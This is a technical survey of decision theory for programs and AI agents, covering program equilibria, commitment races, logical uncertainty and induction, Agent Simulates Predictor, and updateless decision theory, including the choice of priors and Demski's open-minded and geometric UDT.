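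Some transparency is necessary because a player gains by replacing a cooperative program with one that defects if the opponent cannot tell the difference. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always make such undetectable changes, programs do no better than ordinary players, and both defect.

The exact thresholds are less reliable because they come from eight small, hand-picked programs and depend on the assumption about the undecided pairs. If DupocBot's search succeeds in those pairs, full cooperation still occurs at high transparency. But at higher levels of caution, it can also appear at low transparency, disappear as transparency rises, and then return. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level.

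### Running the opponent instead

A program can also find out what its opponent will do by running it. The obvious difficulty is that two programs that run each other will never stop. Caspar Oesterheld's solution is a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the opponent and copies its action:

```
def GroundedFairBot(opponent):
    if random() < epsilon:
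        return "cooperate"
    return opponent(GroundedFairBot)
```

When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually a simulated program cooperates without running anything. The others copy it, so both players cooperate. If ε is 0.01, this takes 99 simulations on average. An opponent that always defects gets 3 with probability 0.01 and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.02. This is less than the 2 it would get if both players cooperated, so two of these programs form an equilibrium. This holds for any ε below one half, though a larger ε makes the programs easier to exploit.

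Cooper and colleagues consider this more practical than searching for proofs because it is easy to write and works even if the opponent is something like a large neural network, about which it may be impossible to prove anything useful. Critch and colleagues reply that a well-ordered proof search can be more efficient, because a single proof can replace a long chain of simulations.

Programs can cooperate even if their designers haven't agreed on a method. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) shows that a program that simulates its opponent and a FairBot that searches for proofs cooperate with each other, and that this pairing is also an equilibrium. CliqueBot would defect against both programs.

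Simulation becomes harder with more players. If each of three programs runs the other two, every run starts almost two new ones on average, and the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, which sets how many levels of simulation they run. Each simulated program receives a shortened list, so it runs fewer levels than the program simulating it.

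These programs can reach almost all the payoffs that Tennenholtz's result allows if they share random numbers. Programs that rely on simulation cannot reach all of those payoffs in every game without shared random numbers.

### When the players want different bargains

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection and the payoffs are symmetrical, so mutual cooperation is an obvious outcome to aim for. Many other games have several good outcomes, and the players disagree about which is best. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give an example in which two AI assistants are arranging a meeting. If they choose different time slots, the meeting doesn't take place and both get 0.

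| Slot that both choose | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose each designer expects the other's program to give way to a firm demand, and so submits one that always insists on its own favourite slot. The programs can read each other's code, but neither responds to it, so both players get 0. Each designer chose reasonably given their beliefs, but at least one of those beliefs was wrong.

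DiGiovanni and colleagues propose adding a renegotiation step. Each program first computes the outcome if both followed their original plans. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs accept the same better one, they switch to it. Here, they could replace any mismatch with slot 3, which gives each player 1 instead of 0.

The designers do not have to agree on a fair bargain in advance. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, each player can do at least as well by accepting renegotiation up to a guaranteed minimum. That minimum is the player's lowest payoff in any efficient outcome, meaning one where neither player can do better without the other doing worse. In this game, it is 1 for each player. One assumption is that opponents will not punish a program for being willing to renegotiate.

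This avoids the worst result but leaves much of the disagreement unresolved. Slots 1 and 2 are each worth a total of 4, while slot 3 is worth 2. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that their method cannot guarantee the players more than this minimum.

Another approach gives each program a standard of fairness. In *Cooperative Oracles*, each player starts with a "fair set", the outcomes in which it does not consider itself exploited. Suppose each player counts a split as fair if it gets 3 and the other gets 2. If each refuses to let the other have more than that fair share, they may end up with 2 each. Neither gains by exaggerating its claim, and the loss is modest. But the designers have to supply the standards, and the players lose more when those standards are further apart.

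### Why neither UDT nor proof search chooses a bargain

Suppose two programs are dividing $10. Each demands a whole number of dollars, and if the demands add up to more than $10, both get nothing. A proof-based agent faces a program that always demands $9. The agent can prove that demanding $1 gives it $1 and demanding more gives it nothing, so it demands $1.

Giving in is the best possible response to that opponent. But a rival designer who knows how the agent works will submit that program, so the agent's ability to prove things about its opponent has made it easier to exploit. Proof search finds what each action leads to given the opponent's code, but it does not account for the possibility that the opponent's designer chose that code because the agent would give in.

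An updateless agent can take this into account by choosing a policy before it learns what the opponent demands. Suppose that a proportion *s* of opponents are stubborn and always demand $9. The rest predict the agent's response, demanding $9 if it would give in and $5 if it would not. A policy of giving in earns $1 every time. Refusing less than $5 earns nothing from the stubborn opponents and $5 from the others, or 5(1 − *s*) dollars on average. Refusing is therefore better if fewer than 80% of opponents are stubborn. Under UDT, the agent makes this comparison, but it has to get the value of *s* from its prior.

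Two updateless agents can also choose incompatible policies. Suppose each thinks there is a 60% chance that the other will give in to a firm demand for $9. Making that demand has an expected value of $5.40, more than an even split would give. If both agents make it, both get nothing. UDT 1.1 doesn't solve this problem, because it coordinates copies of one agent, and these two have different code and goals.

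### Races to commit first

If opponents give in to firm commitments, an agent benefits from committing before they do. *The Commitment Races problem* describes how this incentive could lead agents to make hasty and dangerous commitments. "Before" here refers to the order in which agents learn about each other, not to clock time. In the $10 example, the program that always demands $9 has in effect committed first, because the other agent works out the program's demand before choosing its own.

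This creates an incentive to think less. An agent that studies its opponent may discover that the opponent has made a commitment and conclude that it must give in, so it may prefer to settle its own policy before it looks. The post argues that agents therefore have strong reasons to become updateless as early as possible. But if two agents commit to severe threats before learning about each other, they may have to carry out those threats.

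*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* disputes that the problem is so deep and that time pressure forces agents to commit so quickly. This objection seems plausible when agents can make limited commitments, such as refusing to reward threats, and leave the rest open until they know more. But even a limited commitment has to specify what counts as a threat rather than an ordinary hard bargain. Two agents that draw this line differently can still end up in conflict, even if both have taken plenty of time to think.

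## Choosing with limited computing power

An agent that can read another program's code may not have time to work out what the code will do. Idealised UDT and unlimited proof search both assume the agent has no such limit. An agent following Dai's procedure exactly would have to work out how every candidate world runs for each output it might return. The agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* finds any proof that exists, however long. A real agent has to choose before it has finished all the relevant calculations.

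### Uncertainty about logical facts

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer with one input wire and one output wire. Someone who knows which program the computer runs can still be unsure of its output for two reasons. They may not know the input, perhaps because it depends on a coin toss they did not see. Or they may not have had time to work out the result, for example if the program calculates whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even. They need to observe the coin to resolve the first kind of uncertainty, but they can resolve the second, called logical uncertainty, just by thinking.

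Standard probability theory does not allow logical uncertainty. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is 7, because anything implies a true statement of mathematics. A reasoner who obeys the laws of probability must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

The standard theory is unhelpful in some simple choices when an agent has limited computing power. Oesterheld and Demski imagine an agent that can have either 0.6 for certain or the value of a very distant binary digit of pi, which is 0 or 1. The theory only recommends calculating the digit, which the agent cannot do. Taking the 0.6 seems sensible, because the digit is worth about 0.5 to anyone who cannot predict it. Dai was aware of this gap. *Towards a New Decision Theory* has the agent maximise expected utility under mathematical uncertainty,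 but calls this a "temporary placeholder" until someone finds the right method.

### Agent Simulates Predictor

More computing power can leave an agent worse off. In a version of Newcomb's problem suggested by the AI researcher Gary Drescher, it costs the agent $999,000. The predictor is too weak to run the agent's code but can prove some things about it. The agent can run the predictor's code, so it can calculate the forecast before choosing.

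Once the agent has calculated the predictor's forecast, it treats the forecast as a fixed fact. Taking both boxes is then worth $1,000 more, whatever the forecast is. The predictor can follow this argument without running the agent, so it leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. An agent that could not calculate the forecast, but could prove that the forecast would match its choice, would take one box and get $1,000,000.

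*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* compares two programs that search for proofs. The first has more computing power and searches all proofs in Peano arithmetic. The second has stronger axioms but searches only proofs up to some large length N. It uses ZFC, the usual set of axioms for set theory, which is strong enough to prove that Peano arithmetic is sound.

The agent looks for a proof that some action gives $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. It takes the first action for which it finds such a proof. The predictor fills the opaque box only if it finds a proof that the agent will take only that box.

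| Agent searches | Predictor searches | Agent takes | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZFC proofs up to length N | All Peano arithmetic proofs | One box | $1,000,000 |
| All Peano arithmetic proofs | ZFC proofs up to length N | Both boxes | $1,000 |

In the first case, the agent can prove that the predictor's system is sound, so whatever the predictor proves about the agent is true. The agent's search is finite, so the predictor can find out what the agent does by writing out each step of the search. ZFC has a short proof of both facts, so the agent can prove that taking one box gives $1,000,000. It cannot prove that any action gives $1,001,000, because it would then take that action and the predictor would foresee it.

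In the second case, ZFC can prove the following:

1. Suppose the predictor fills the box. Its search is finite, so the agent can write it out and prove that the box is full. The agent then proves that taking both boxes gives $1,001,000, and takes both.
2. Suppose the predictor leaves the box empty. The agent can prove this too. The best result it can prove is $1,000 for taking both boxes, so it takes both.
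3. The agent therefore takes both boxes in either case.

This proof is short enough for the predictor to find, so the predictor leaves the box empty. *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* obtains the same two results for programs with much more computing power, one with a halting oracle and the other with an oracle that can also answer questions a halting oracle cannot answer. The agent's problem is therefore its power relative to the predictor's, and strengthening both does not remove it.

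Time limits can also cause failure when the agent is the weaker program. Suppose the predictor runs the agent for N steps and assumes it will take both boxes if it has not finished by then. Any proof about the problem has to include N, which takes about log₂ N bits to write if N is a large random number. There are about N texts of that length, so an agent that tries them all in order will run out of time. If N has a short definition, such as a tower of exponents, the proof can be much shorter. An agent that keeps track of its own running time can then find the proof and take one box before the limit.

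### Whether the problem is fair

In a fair problem, the payoff depends on what the agent does, not on how it thinks. In *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem*, Chris Leong doubts that Agent Simulates Predictor is fair, because the predictor can only predict agents whose code is simple enough. Two agents might both take one box, but only the simpler agent would get the million, because the predictor could not prove anything about the more complex one.

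A commenter replied that Drescher's problem is a simplified form of a real difficulty in bargaining. For example, an agent that gives in to a demand for $9 out of $10 invites that demand because it can predict its opponent. Soares and Fallenstein discuss a game of this kind and find it unsatisfactory that an agent can do worse by being better at prediction. Leong answers that this is part of dealing with other agents, and that in some games a player who is too clever gives the others a reason to remove that player.

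Another commenter imagines a long series of these problems, in which each predictor can learn from all the earlier rounds. The predictors would eventually learn the agent's policy, however complicated its code, and would treat two agents with the same policy alike. This is a good reason to call the repeated problem fair, but it does not apply to a first encounter. An agent that can calculate the forecast could also do the opposite of what it predicts, so no weak predictor can be right about every stronger agent.

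A designer has reason to care about this problem if the agent will bargain with weaker opponents. One solution is for the agent to choose its policy before it calculates the forecast. In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski calls this an "all-upside" case, because the same agent that takes one box gets the million. In counterfactual mugging, a "mixed-upside" case, the agent that pays only loses money, and the gain goes to a version of itself that it no longer believes exists. Whether paying is worthwhile depends on the prior, which is much harder to specify when the uncertainty is mathematical.

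### Counterfactual mugging with a mathematical coin

Suppose the predictor in counterfactual mugging uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin. If the digit is even, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it is odd, the predictor pays $100 to an agent that would have paid had the digit been even. Before anyone has calculated the digit, paying looks like a good policy, as it does with an ordinary coin. But once the agent learns that the digit is even, it knows that an odd digit is logically impossible, and none of the worlds it considers contains one. An agent that is updateless only about what it observes will therefore refuse to pay.

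The agent will pay only if it is logically updateless. Such an agent chooses its policy using the probabilities it assigned to mathematical statements before it did certain calculations, even after it knows the results.

A commenter on Demski's post tried to achieve this with limited proof searches. With the stakes used here, the problem is:

```
def U():
    if digit() is even:                      # deciding this takes a long proof
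        return -10 if A() == "pay" else 0
    if a medium proof shows "if digit() is even, A() = pay":
        return 100
    return 0
```

A() uses only short proofs. For each action, it looks for a proof of what it would get if the digit is even and if it is odd, then adds the two amounts. A() can prove that medium proofs are long enough to write out its whole run, so it finds that paying gives −10 in the even case and 100 in the odd case, for a total of 90.

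Refusing could look better only if a refusing agent would also receive the $100. That would require a medium proof that A() pays if the digit is even. But if A() refuses, another medium proof shows that it refuses. Together, the two proofs would establish that the digit is odd, which by assumption takes a long proof, so A() pays.

The agent seems to succeed, but it pays only because it cannot evaluate any other option. It has not shown that refusing is worse, because it cannot prove that the digit is hard to calculate. As far as it can tell, there may be a medium proof that the digit is odd, in which case the predictor would reward every agent. It therefore cannot work out a value for refusing.

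### How much mathematics to ignore

An agent that uses probabilities could learn from experience that remote digits of pi are hard to calculate. It would still have to decide which of its calculations to ignore. Demski raises the case of a mugging that depends on whether a large number is prime. Suppose the number is close to 10¹⁰⁰. The predictor asks for $10 if it is not prime, and if it is prime, pays $1,000 to an agent that would have paid. About one number in 230 of this size is prime, but a few easy checks change the probability:

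| What the agent takes into account | Probability that the number is prime | Average value of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Its size | 0.43% | −$5.61 |
| Also that it is odd | 0.87% | −$1.23 |
| Also that 3 does not divide it | 1.30% | +$3.16 |
| A full test, which shows it is not prime | 0 | −$10.00 |

The agent should refuse after the first two steps, pay after the third and refuse again after the full test. Nothing in the problem indicates where the agent should stop. It cannot ignore mathematics altogether, because then it would not understand the offer.

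One suggestion is to let the agent think for a short, fixed time, choose a program to act for it, and then run that program. The program could calculate a digit of pi before betting on it, but pay in a counterfactual mugging without using the result. Demski points out that this only moves the difficulty to deciding how long the agent should think before choosing. If it thinks too briefly, it may choose a terrible program, but if it thinks for too long, it will already have calculated the digit.

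The value of paying also depends on how the predictor picks its statements. Suppose it says that it would have paid $100 if the second prime number were 4, but only to an agent that pays $1 when the statement is false. If the predictor picks true and false statements equally often, a policy of paying is worth $49.50 per offer on average, so paying can make sense even when the statement is obviously false. If the predictor looks for false statements, the same policy loses $1 every time. The agent can sometimes replace a puzzling question about its mathematical prior with an ordinary one about the predictor's habits, though it then needs a prior over those habits.

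### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues provide a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them over time. They treat each probability as the market price of a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents represents a probability of 30%. A slow process proves theorems one after another, and the aim is to set sensible prices long before the proofs arrive.

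A trader is a program that buys and sells shares at each day's prices. It exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay below some fixed amount. A trader is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than some power of the number of days. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no efficient trader can exploit.

For example, suppose a provable sentence always costs less than 90 cents. A trader could buy one share every day and make at least 10 cents on each once the proof appeared. Its profits would grow without limit, so the price of a provable sentence must approach $1.

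Similar reasoning applies to statements that look random. Suppose the market prices "the *n*th digit of pi is 7" at 15 cents for every large *n*. A trader that kept selling these shares would receive 15 cents for each and pay out $1 about one time in ten, for an average profit of 5 cents. If no efficient method predicts the digits, the price must approach 10 cents.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can generate such prices. Each day, their algorithm combines a growing list of traders with limited budgets into one large trader. It then sets prices at which this trader can make almost no money.

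The logical induction algorithm is far too slow to use, and its guarantees mostly concern what happens eventually. No program can calculate in advance how long a logical inductor will take to become confident of any given provable sentence, because such a program could be used to decide whether any sentence is provable, which is impossible. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no upper limit on what a reasoner with limited computing power can achieve and no useful estimate of how much computing a task will need.

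### Choosing with a logical inductor

Logical induction is a theory of belief, but an agent can choose with it by calculating each action's expected utility from the market's prices. The probability of B given A is the price of "A and B" divided by the price of A. Once the price of "this remote digit of pi is 7" has settled near 10 cents, the agent can accept the bet on that digit, which a proof-based agent declines.

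However, Oesterheld and Demski report that this approach fails because of a difficulty with counterfactuals that Garrabrant pointed out in 2017. Suppose the agent chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill every day. One trader has most of the money in the market and bets that if the agent takes the $10, it will get nothing. This bet is void on any day when the agent takes the $5. The bets make the $10 look worthless, so the agent takes the $5 and the trader never loses money.

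This resembles a spurious proof, except that the mistake comes from untested beliefs. The definition of a logical inductor allows this mistake, though not every logical inductor makes it. In this simple case, the market could avoid it by giving probability 1 to everything already proved, since the code shows what each bill is worth. This fix does not help when the agent has to learn the results of its actions from experience.

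The usual remedy is exploration, in which the agent takes any action whose probability has fallen below some small number, such as 1%. It then takes the $10 often enough to learn what it is worth, and ends up taking the $5 only about 1% of the time. But if one of the actions is dangerous, taking it even 1% of the time could be disastrous.

Exploration can also lead the agent to learn the worse choice when the agent's payoff depends on a prediction of what it will do. Suppose the agent also receives $100 multiplied by the probability the market gives to its taking the $5. An agent that always took the $5 would get about $105 a day. But the market cannot predict when the agent will explore, so the extra payment on any given day is the same whichever bill the agent takes. Taking the $10 therefore always appears to pay $5 more, and the agent settles on it and gets about $11 a day. In the same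 way, the agent can learn to defect against a program that is trying to imitate it.

Updating poses a separate obstacle. Suppose the agent knows a secret bit, 0 or 1 with equal probability, that a very powerful predictor does not know. The agent takes $5 or $10 as before. When the bit is 1, the agent also gets $100 if the predictor expects it to take the $5 when the bit is 0. The best policy is to take the $5 when the bit is 0 and the $10 when it is 1, which is worth (5 + 110) / 2 = $57.50 on average.

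The agent described above takes the $10 every time and averages $10. When the bit is 1, it cannot change what it would have done if the bit had been 0, and when the bit is 0, it gets no reward for taking the $5. People face similar choices when they keep a secret or play poker, where how they play a weak hand affects what others infer when they play a strong one.

UDT 1.1 would find the best policy if it had an ordinary prior, but a logical inductor has no fixed prior. Its early prices may be poor guesses even about simple mathematics, and its later prices already reflect the calculations that an updateless agent would need to ignore.

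### Bounded inductive rationality

Oesterheld and Demski avoid assigning values to actions the agent does not take. Their theory judges an agent by how it learns over a long series of decisions, each with a reward between 0 and 1. In every round, the agent chooses an option and estimates its reward. It also considers many hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a reward. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

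- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it gets.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent keeps testing it by following its recommendations. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if, in these tests, the total shortfall between promises and rewards grows without limit.

Suppose that in each round an agent chooses between a guaranteed amount *x*, which varies, and a payoff equal to a new, remote binary digit of pi. One hypothesis always recommends *x* and promises *x*. That promise always holds, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least *x*. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent cannot predict the digits, following this hypothesis in tests earns about 0.5 on average, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least 0.49 too. The same holds for promises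 of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. To earn as much as it estimates, the agent has to take the digit when *x* is below 0.5 and take *x* when it is above.

An auction can produce this behaviour. Each hypothesis bids the reward it predicts, up to the money it has, and the agent follows the highest bidder. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward, so hypotheses that predict too much reward run out of money. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so it can eventually bid again. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, which keeps the agent's average overestimate near zero.

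The theory also works where perfect logical knowledge leads to a contradiction. Suppose option A gives a reward of 0.5, and option B gives 1 if the agent's program chooses A in this same problem and 0 if it chooses B. An agent that knew which option it would choose would prefer the other one. A common standard in machine learning is to minimise regret, the difference between the agent's reward and what another option would have given, but an agent that doesn't randomise has a regret of 0.5 here whichever option it takes. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take A almost every time, because the hypothesis that recommends A predicts a reward of 0.5, and A always gives that reward.

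More generally, if the agent can easily identify an option that guarantees some reward whenever chosen, its average reward will eventually be at least that high. It therefore learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem if doing so reliably produces the million. The theorem shows that two such agents can also learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, although each considers only the current round, but it does not guarantee that they will. With the payoffs used earlier, it guarantees each player only an average of at least 1, which is what both get if they defect.

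The tradeoff is that the theory does not guarantee that any particular decision will be good. An agent can choose badly for a very long time and still meet both conditions. It also needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers, so it cannot consider every program that runs as fast as it does. And because it keeps testing hypotheses that predict high rewards, it is poorly suited to settings where one mistake could be fatal.

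Under the theory, only the reward in the current round matters, so the agent has no reason to pay in counterfactual mugging, whether the coin is physical or mathematical. The theory also doesn't fully solve Agent Simulates Predictor. Suppose the agent normally takes both boxes and occasionally tests the hypothesis that taking one box will give it $1,000,000. If the predictor is too weak to foresee these tests, the opaque box is empty in every test. The hypothesis then builds up a bad record, and the agent can meet both conditions while getting $1,000 in almost every round.

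## Setting the prior and deciding how much evidence to use

An updateless agent judges every policy by its prior, so a mistake in the prior can affect its choices for as long as it runs. An updateful agent with a poor prior can often recover, because it revises its probabilities after each observation. An updateless agent cannot recover in this way if its present choice affects what would have happened in some other case, because it keeps giving that case its full prior weight even after its observations have ruled the case out.

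Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) illustrates this with Lizard World, whose inhabitants reward agents for having an updateful policy. Suppose an agent lives on Earth and faces a counterfactual mugging in which paying is worth $45 on average. Its prior gives probability *p* to Lizard World, where the lizards would pay $1,000,000 to an agent that refuses such offers on Earth. Refusing is worth $1,000,000*p* and paying is worth $45(1 − *p*), so the agent refuses if *p* is above about one in 22,000. It refuses for the sake of the lizards' reward even if it has lived on Earth for decades and is certain that the lizards don't exist.

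The usual claim that updateless agents pay in counterfactual mugging therefore assumes that nothing else in the prior outweighs the offer. This is easy to assume in a textbook problem, where the prior contains only the problem itself. A real agent has to learn which problem it faces, so it needs a broad prior that gives some probability to many strange worlds.

A defender of UDT can reply that the agent gives up money on Earth only when its prior provides a good reason. Demski answers that such a reason is only as good as the prior. People can sensibly expect their later beliefs to be more accurate than their present ones, even though they can't yet say what those beliefs will be.

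### The same mugging every week

Demski also describes a mugging that never ends. Every week, a predictor asks the agent for $100 because a certain digit of pi, the same one each time, is even. If the digit had been odd, the predictor would have given the agent $10,000 every week, provided the agent would have paid in the even case.

If the prior gives each result a probability of one half, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 a week on average. This calculation is the same every week, so an updateless agent whose prior leaves the digit open pays forever. After ten years it has given away about $52,000 for the sake of a world it knows is logically impossible. It would refuse only if its prior gave the odd result a probability below 1 in 101.

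Demski expects many readers to be willing to make the first few payments but to feel foolish by the hundredth, even though the agent learns nothing new about the digit between those payments. Someone who wants to pay at first and stop later needs a rule that gradually reduces the prior's influence on the decision.

Demski suggests one such rule, Eventual Learning. The agent follows UDT at every moment, but with a prior that it has updated only on its older observations. The cut-off keeps moving forward, so the agent eventually takes every observation into account. For example, it might use only what it learned in the first half of its life so far. If it learned the digit in week 50, it would pay until about week 100 and then stop. If the predictor used a new digit each week, the agent could go on paying, because that week's digit would always be too recent to count. The agent would also stop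 acting for the sake of the lizards once it had updated on enough evidence that it lived on Earth.

The disadvantage is that the agent's plans conflict over time. In week 50, its current prior favours paying forever, but the agent can foresee that it will stop. Demski does not insist that rationality requires Eventual Learning, and offers it mainly to show that a UDT agent can refuse to learn in ways that seem bad.

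### Whose prior to use

Suppose developers knew exactly what people value, had a working version of UDT, and only had to choose the prior. Demski imagines a supporter of UDT recommending the developers' own prior. A much broader prior would make the AI give up real benefits for the sake of worlds that nobody believes in. A much better informed prior might already include the digit of pi, and the AI would then turn down bargains that the developers would have endorsed.

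Nobody can write down their own prior in full. Suppose an AI's developers narrow theirs down to two candidates, and only the AI will be able to work out which is correct. If giving weight to the wrong candidate could cause a catastrophe, the developers will want the AI to learn which is right rather than split its weight between them forever. In that case, even a supporter of updateless decision theory (UDT) has a reason to want some updating.

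Researchers also disagree about how early the prior should be. Wyeth (2025), in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, reports the view that an agent should act on the commitments it would have made as early as possible, even before it existed, because other agents may have examined its code when deciding whether to create it. At that point it would know nothing about the universe except what pure reason can establish. If the agent also keeps its early guesses about mathematics, one mistaken guess could commit it to a bad strategy forever. Wyeth would not build a robot that way. A special prior might make nearly every commitment look bad until the agent knew a lot, but Wyeth knows of no such prior.

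### Learning what people value

The conflict with learning matters most if an AI has to find out what people want. In *Geometric UDT* (2025), Demski gives an example where developers know that people value either rainbows (the rainbow world) or puppies (the puppy world) and consider the two equally likely. The AI will be able to tell which world it is in within three seconds of starting. It can fill the universe with rainbows, worth 100 in the rainbow world, or with puppies, worth 90 in the puppy world.

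The best policy depends on whether people care only about their own world. If they do, making whatever people turn out to value is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95, while always making rainbows is worth 50. An updateless agent therefore learns what people value and acts on it.

Now suppose that people who value rainbows want them equally in both worlds, and likewise for people who value puppies. Always making rainbows is worth 200 if people value rainbows and nothing if they value puppies, for an average of 100. Making what people value in each world still averages 95.

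| Policy | People care only about their own world | People care equally about both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always rainbows | 50 | **100** |
| What people in that world value | **95** | 95 |
| What people in the other world value | 0 | 95 |

In the right-hand column, an updateless agent makes rainbows whatever it learns. Even if it is certain three seconds after starting that people value puppies, it makes no puppies.

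Demski calls values of this kind "nosy neighbours". There are ordinary ways to come to care about a world that does not exist. Someone in the puppy world might run a detailed simulation of the rainbow world, and people might care about what happens in it. Others might care about patterns in an abstract mathematical system, whether or not anyone runs it. Demski is unwilling to give all such hypotheses a probability of zero, because real human values may be nosy.

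The failure can happen even if people care less about the other world than about their own. Suppose they value things in the other world at a fraction *n* of their value in their own. Always making rainbows is then worth 50 + 50*n*, which is more than 95 when *n* is above 0.9. If puppies were worth only 10 instead of 90, the threshold would fall to 0.1. The danger is therefore greatest when one set of possible values is much easier to satisfy than another.

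### Open-minded updatelessness

An agent may also have a poor prior because it never thought of an important possibility. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) studies this problem with a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or drive on. Alice's opponent predicts her policy and moves first. Alice gets 0 if the opponent swerves and she drives on, −1 if the opponent drives on and she swerves, and −10 if they crash.

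Alice believes that her opponent will respond sensibly to her policy, so she commits to driving straight whatever happens. The opponent drives straight anyway. It occurs to her only then that some opponents are "crazy" and drive straight regardless of her policy.

A closed-minded updateless agent keeps to its plan and crashes. An open-minded one works out what prior probability it should have given to crazy opponents, had it thought of them, and follows the best policy under this corrected prior. If that probability is *c*, always driving on is worth −10*c* and swerving when the opponent drives on is worth −1, so Alice should swerve if *c* is above 10%.

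This differs from ordinary updating. After seeing the opponent drive on, an updateful Alice would swerve whatever the prior was, because she loses 1 by swerving and 10 by crashing. An open-minded Alice who thinks the correct prior was 5% still drives on and crashes.

Opponents can exploit open-mindedness. A sensible opponent who foresees that Alice will revise her prior can drive on to make her think of crazy opponents. She then swerves and gets −1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 0 from the same opponent. Macé and colleagues show that no policy can always be both the best under the revised prior and safe from this exploitation. They prefer the best policy under the revised prior, and their reasoning is sound if Alice trusts that prior. If it gives crazy opponents a probability of one half, she loses 5 on average by never swerving.

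The proposal does not specify how to set the revised prior. One suggestion in the philosophical literature is to keep the relative probabilities of the old hypotheses unchanged when assigning a probability to the new one. Critics have pointed out that discovering a new possibility can itself be evidence about which old hypotheses are more likely.

### Geometric UDT

Demski's 2025 proposal applies the open-minded idea to the puppies and rainbows. It treats the hypotheses in the prior as if they were parties to a negotiation and uses a standard rule from bargaining theory, the Nash bargaining solution:

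1. Divide the prior into hypotheses, such as "people value rainbows" and "people value puppies".
2. Work out what an updateful agent would do, and use this as the fallback. Calculate its expected utility under each hypothesis.
3. For any other policy, calculate the gain over the fallback under each hypothesis.
4. Choose the policy that makes the product of these gains as large as possible.

An example with different numbers shows how this can improve on updating. Suppose people care equally about both worlds. In the rainbow world, the AI can make rainbows worth 100 or puppies worth 300. In the puppy world, it can make puppies worth 100 or rainbows worth 300. The fallback gives people what they value in each world, which is worth 100 under either hypothesis. If the AI instead makes puppies in the rainbow world and rainbows in the puppy world, the result is worth 300 under either hypothesis.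 Both gains over the fallback are 200, and their product is 40,000, the highest available. Always making rainbows is not acceptable, because it leaves people who value puppies with nothing.

With Demski's original numbers, no such bargain exists. Let *s* be the total share of the two worlds that the AI devotes to rainbows, from 0 (none in either) to 2 (all of both). The result is worth 100*s* if people value rainbows and 90(2 − *s*) if they value puppies. The fallback has *s* = 1, which gives 100 and 90. A higher *s* is worse for people who value puppies, and a lower *s* is worse for people who value rainbows. The product of the gains is −9,000(*s* − 1)², which is never above zero, so the fallback stands and the AI makes what people actually value. (Giving each world what people in the other world value ties with this, so the designer has to specify that the fallback wins ties.)

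Geometric UDT can still count as updateless, but with a different prior. If the probability of the rainbow hypothesis were 9/19 (about 47.4%) instead of 50%, every policy in this example would have the same expected utility, so the policy of making what people value would be as good as any other. Demski calls this kind of adjusted prior "fair" and the agent's actual estimate its "honest" prior.

The agent's decision depends heavily on how the designer divides the prior and chooses the fallback. Suppose the fallback in counterfactual mugging is to refuse. If "heads" and "tails" are separate hypotheses, the agent refuses, because paying would leave it worse off under heads. If one hypothesis covers both outcomes, the agent pays.

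In a bargaining example from Demski's 2024 essay, the fallback in each case is to end up with nothing. The agent starts with $500 and faces five muggings that all depend on the same coin, each with a $100 payment and a $10,000 reward.

| Times the agent would pay | Final money if asked to pay | Final money if rewarded | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $400 | $10,500 | 4,200,000 |
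| 2 | $300 | $20,500 | **6,150,000** |
| 3 | $200 | $30,500 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $100 | $40,500 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $0 | $50,500 | 0 |

The agent pays twice and then stops, which matches the common feeling about the endless mugging. An agent that maximised its average would pay all five times. If the fallback were to refuse and keep the $500, the agent would never pay.

### Objections to the bargain

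A single pair of opposed hypotheses can block every improvement. The bargain over cheap rainbows and puppies might also include one hypothesis that people want as many statues as possible and another that they want as few as possible. Any change in the number of statues makes the outcome worse under one of the two. If the number stays the same, the gain under both is zero, so the product of all the gains is zero however much people gain from the rainbows and puppies. The rule therefore ranks the improvement and the fallback equally.

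Demski accepts this objection and expects the problem to be common with machine learning, which may involve so many possible utility functions that every one has an exact opposite. One possible remedy is to require improvements only for a "winning coalition" of hypotheses that very probably includes the correct one. But somebody would have to choose the coalition, and a poor choice could exclude what people really value.

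A reader found a smaller flaw in the formula. If a policy is worse than the fallback under two hypotheses, multiplying the two losses gives a positive number, so the rule may choose it. A designer can prevent this by considering only policies that are at least as good as the fallback under every hypothesis.

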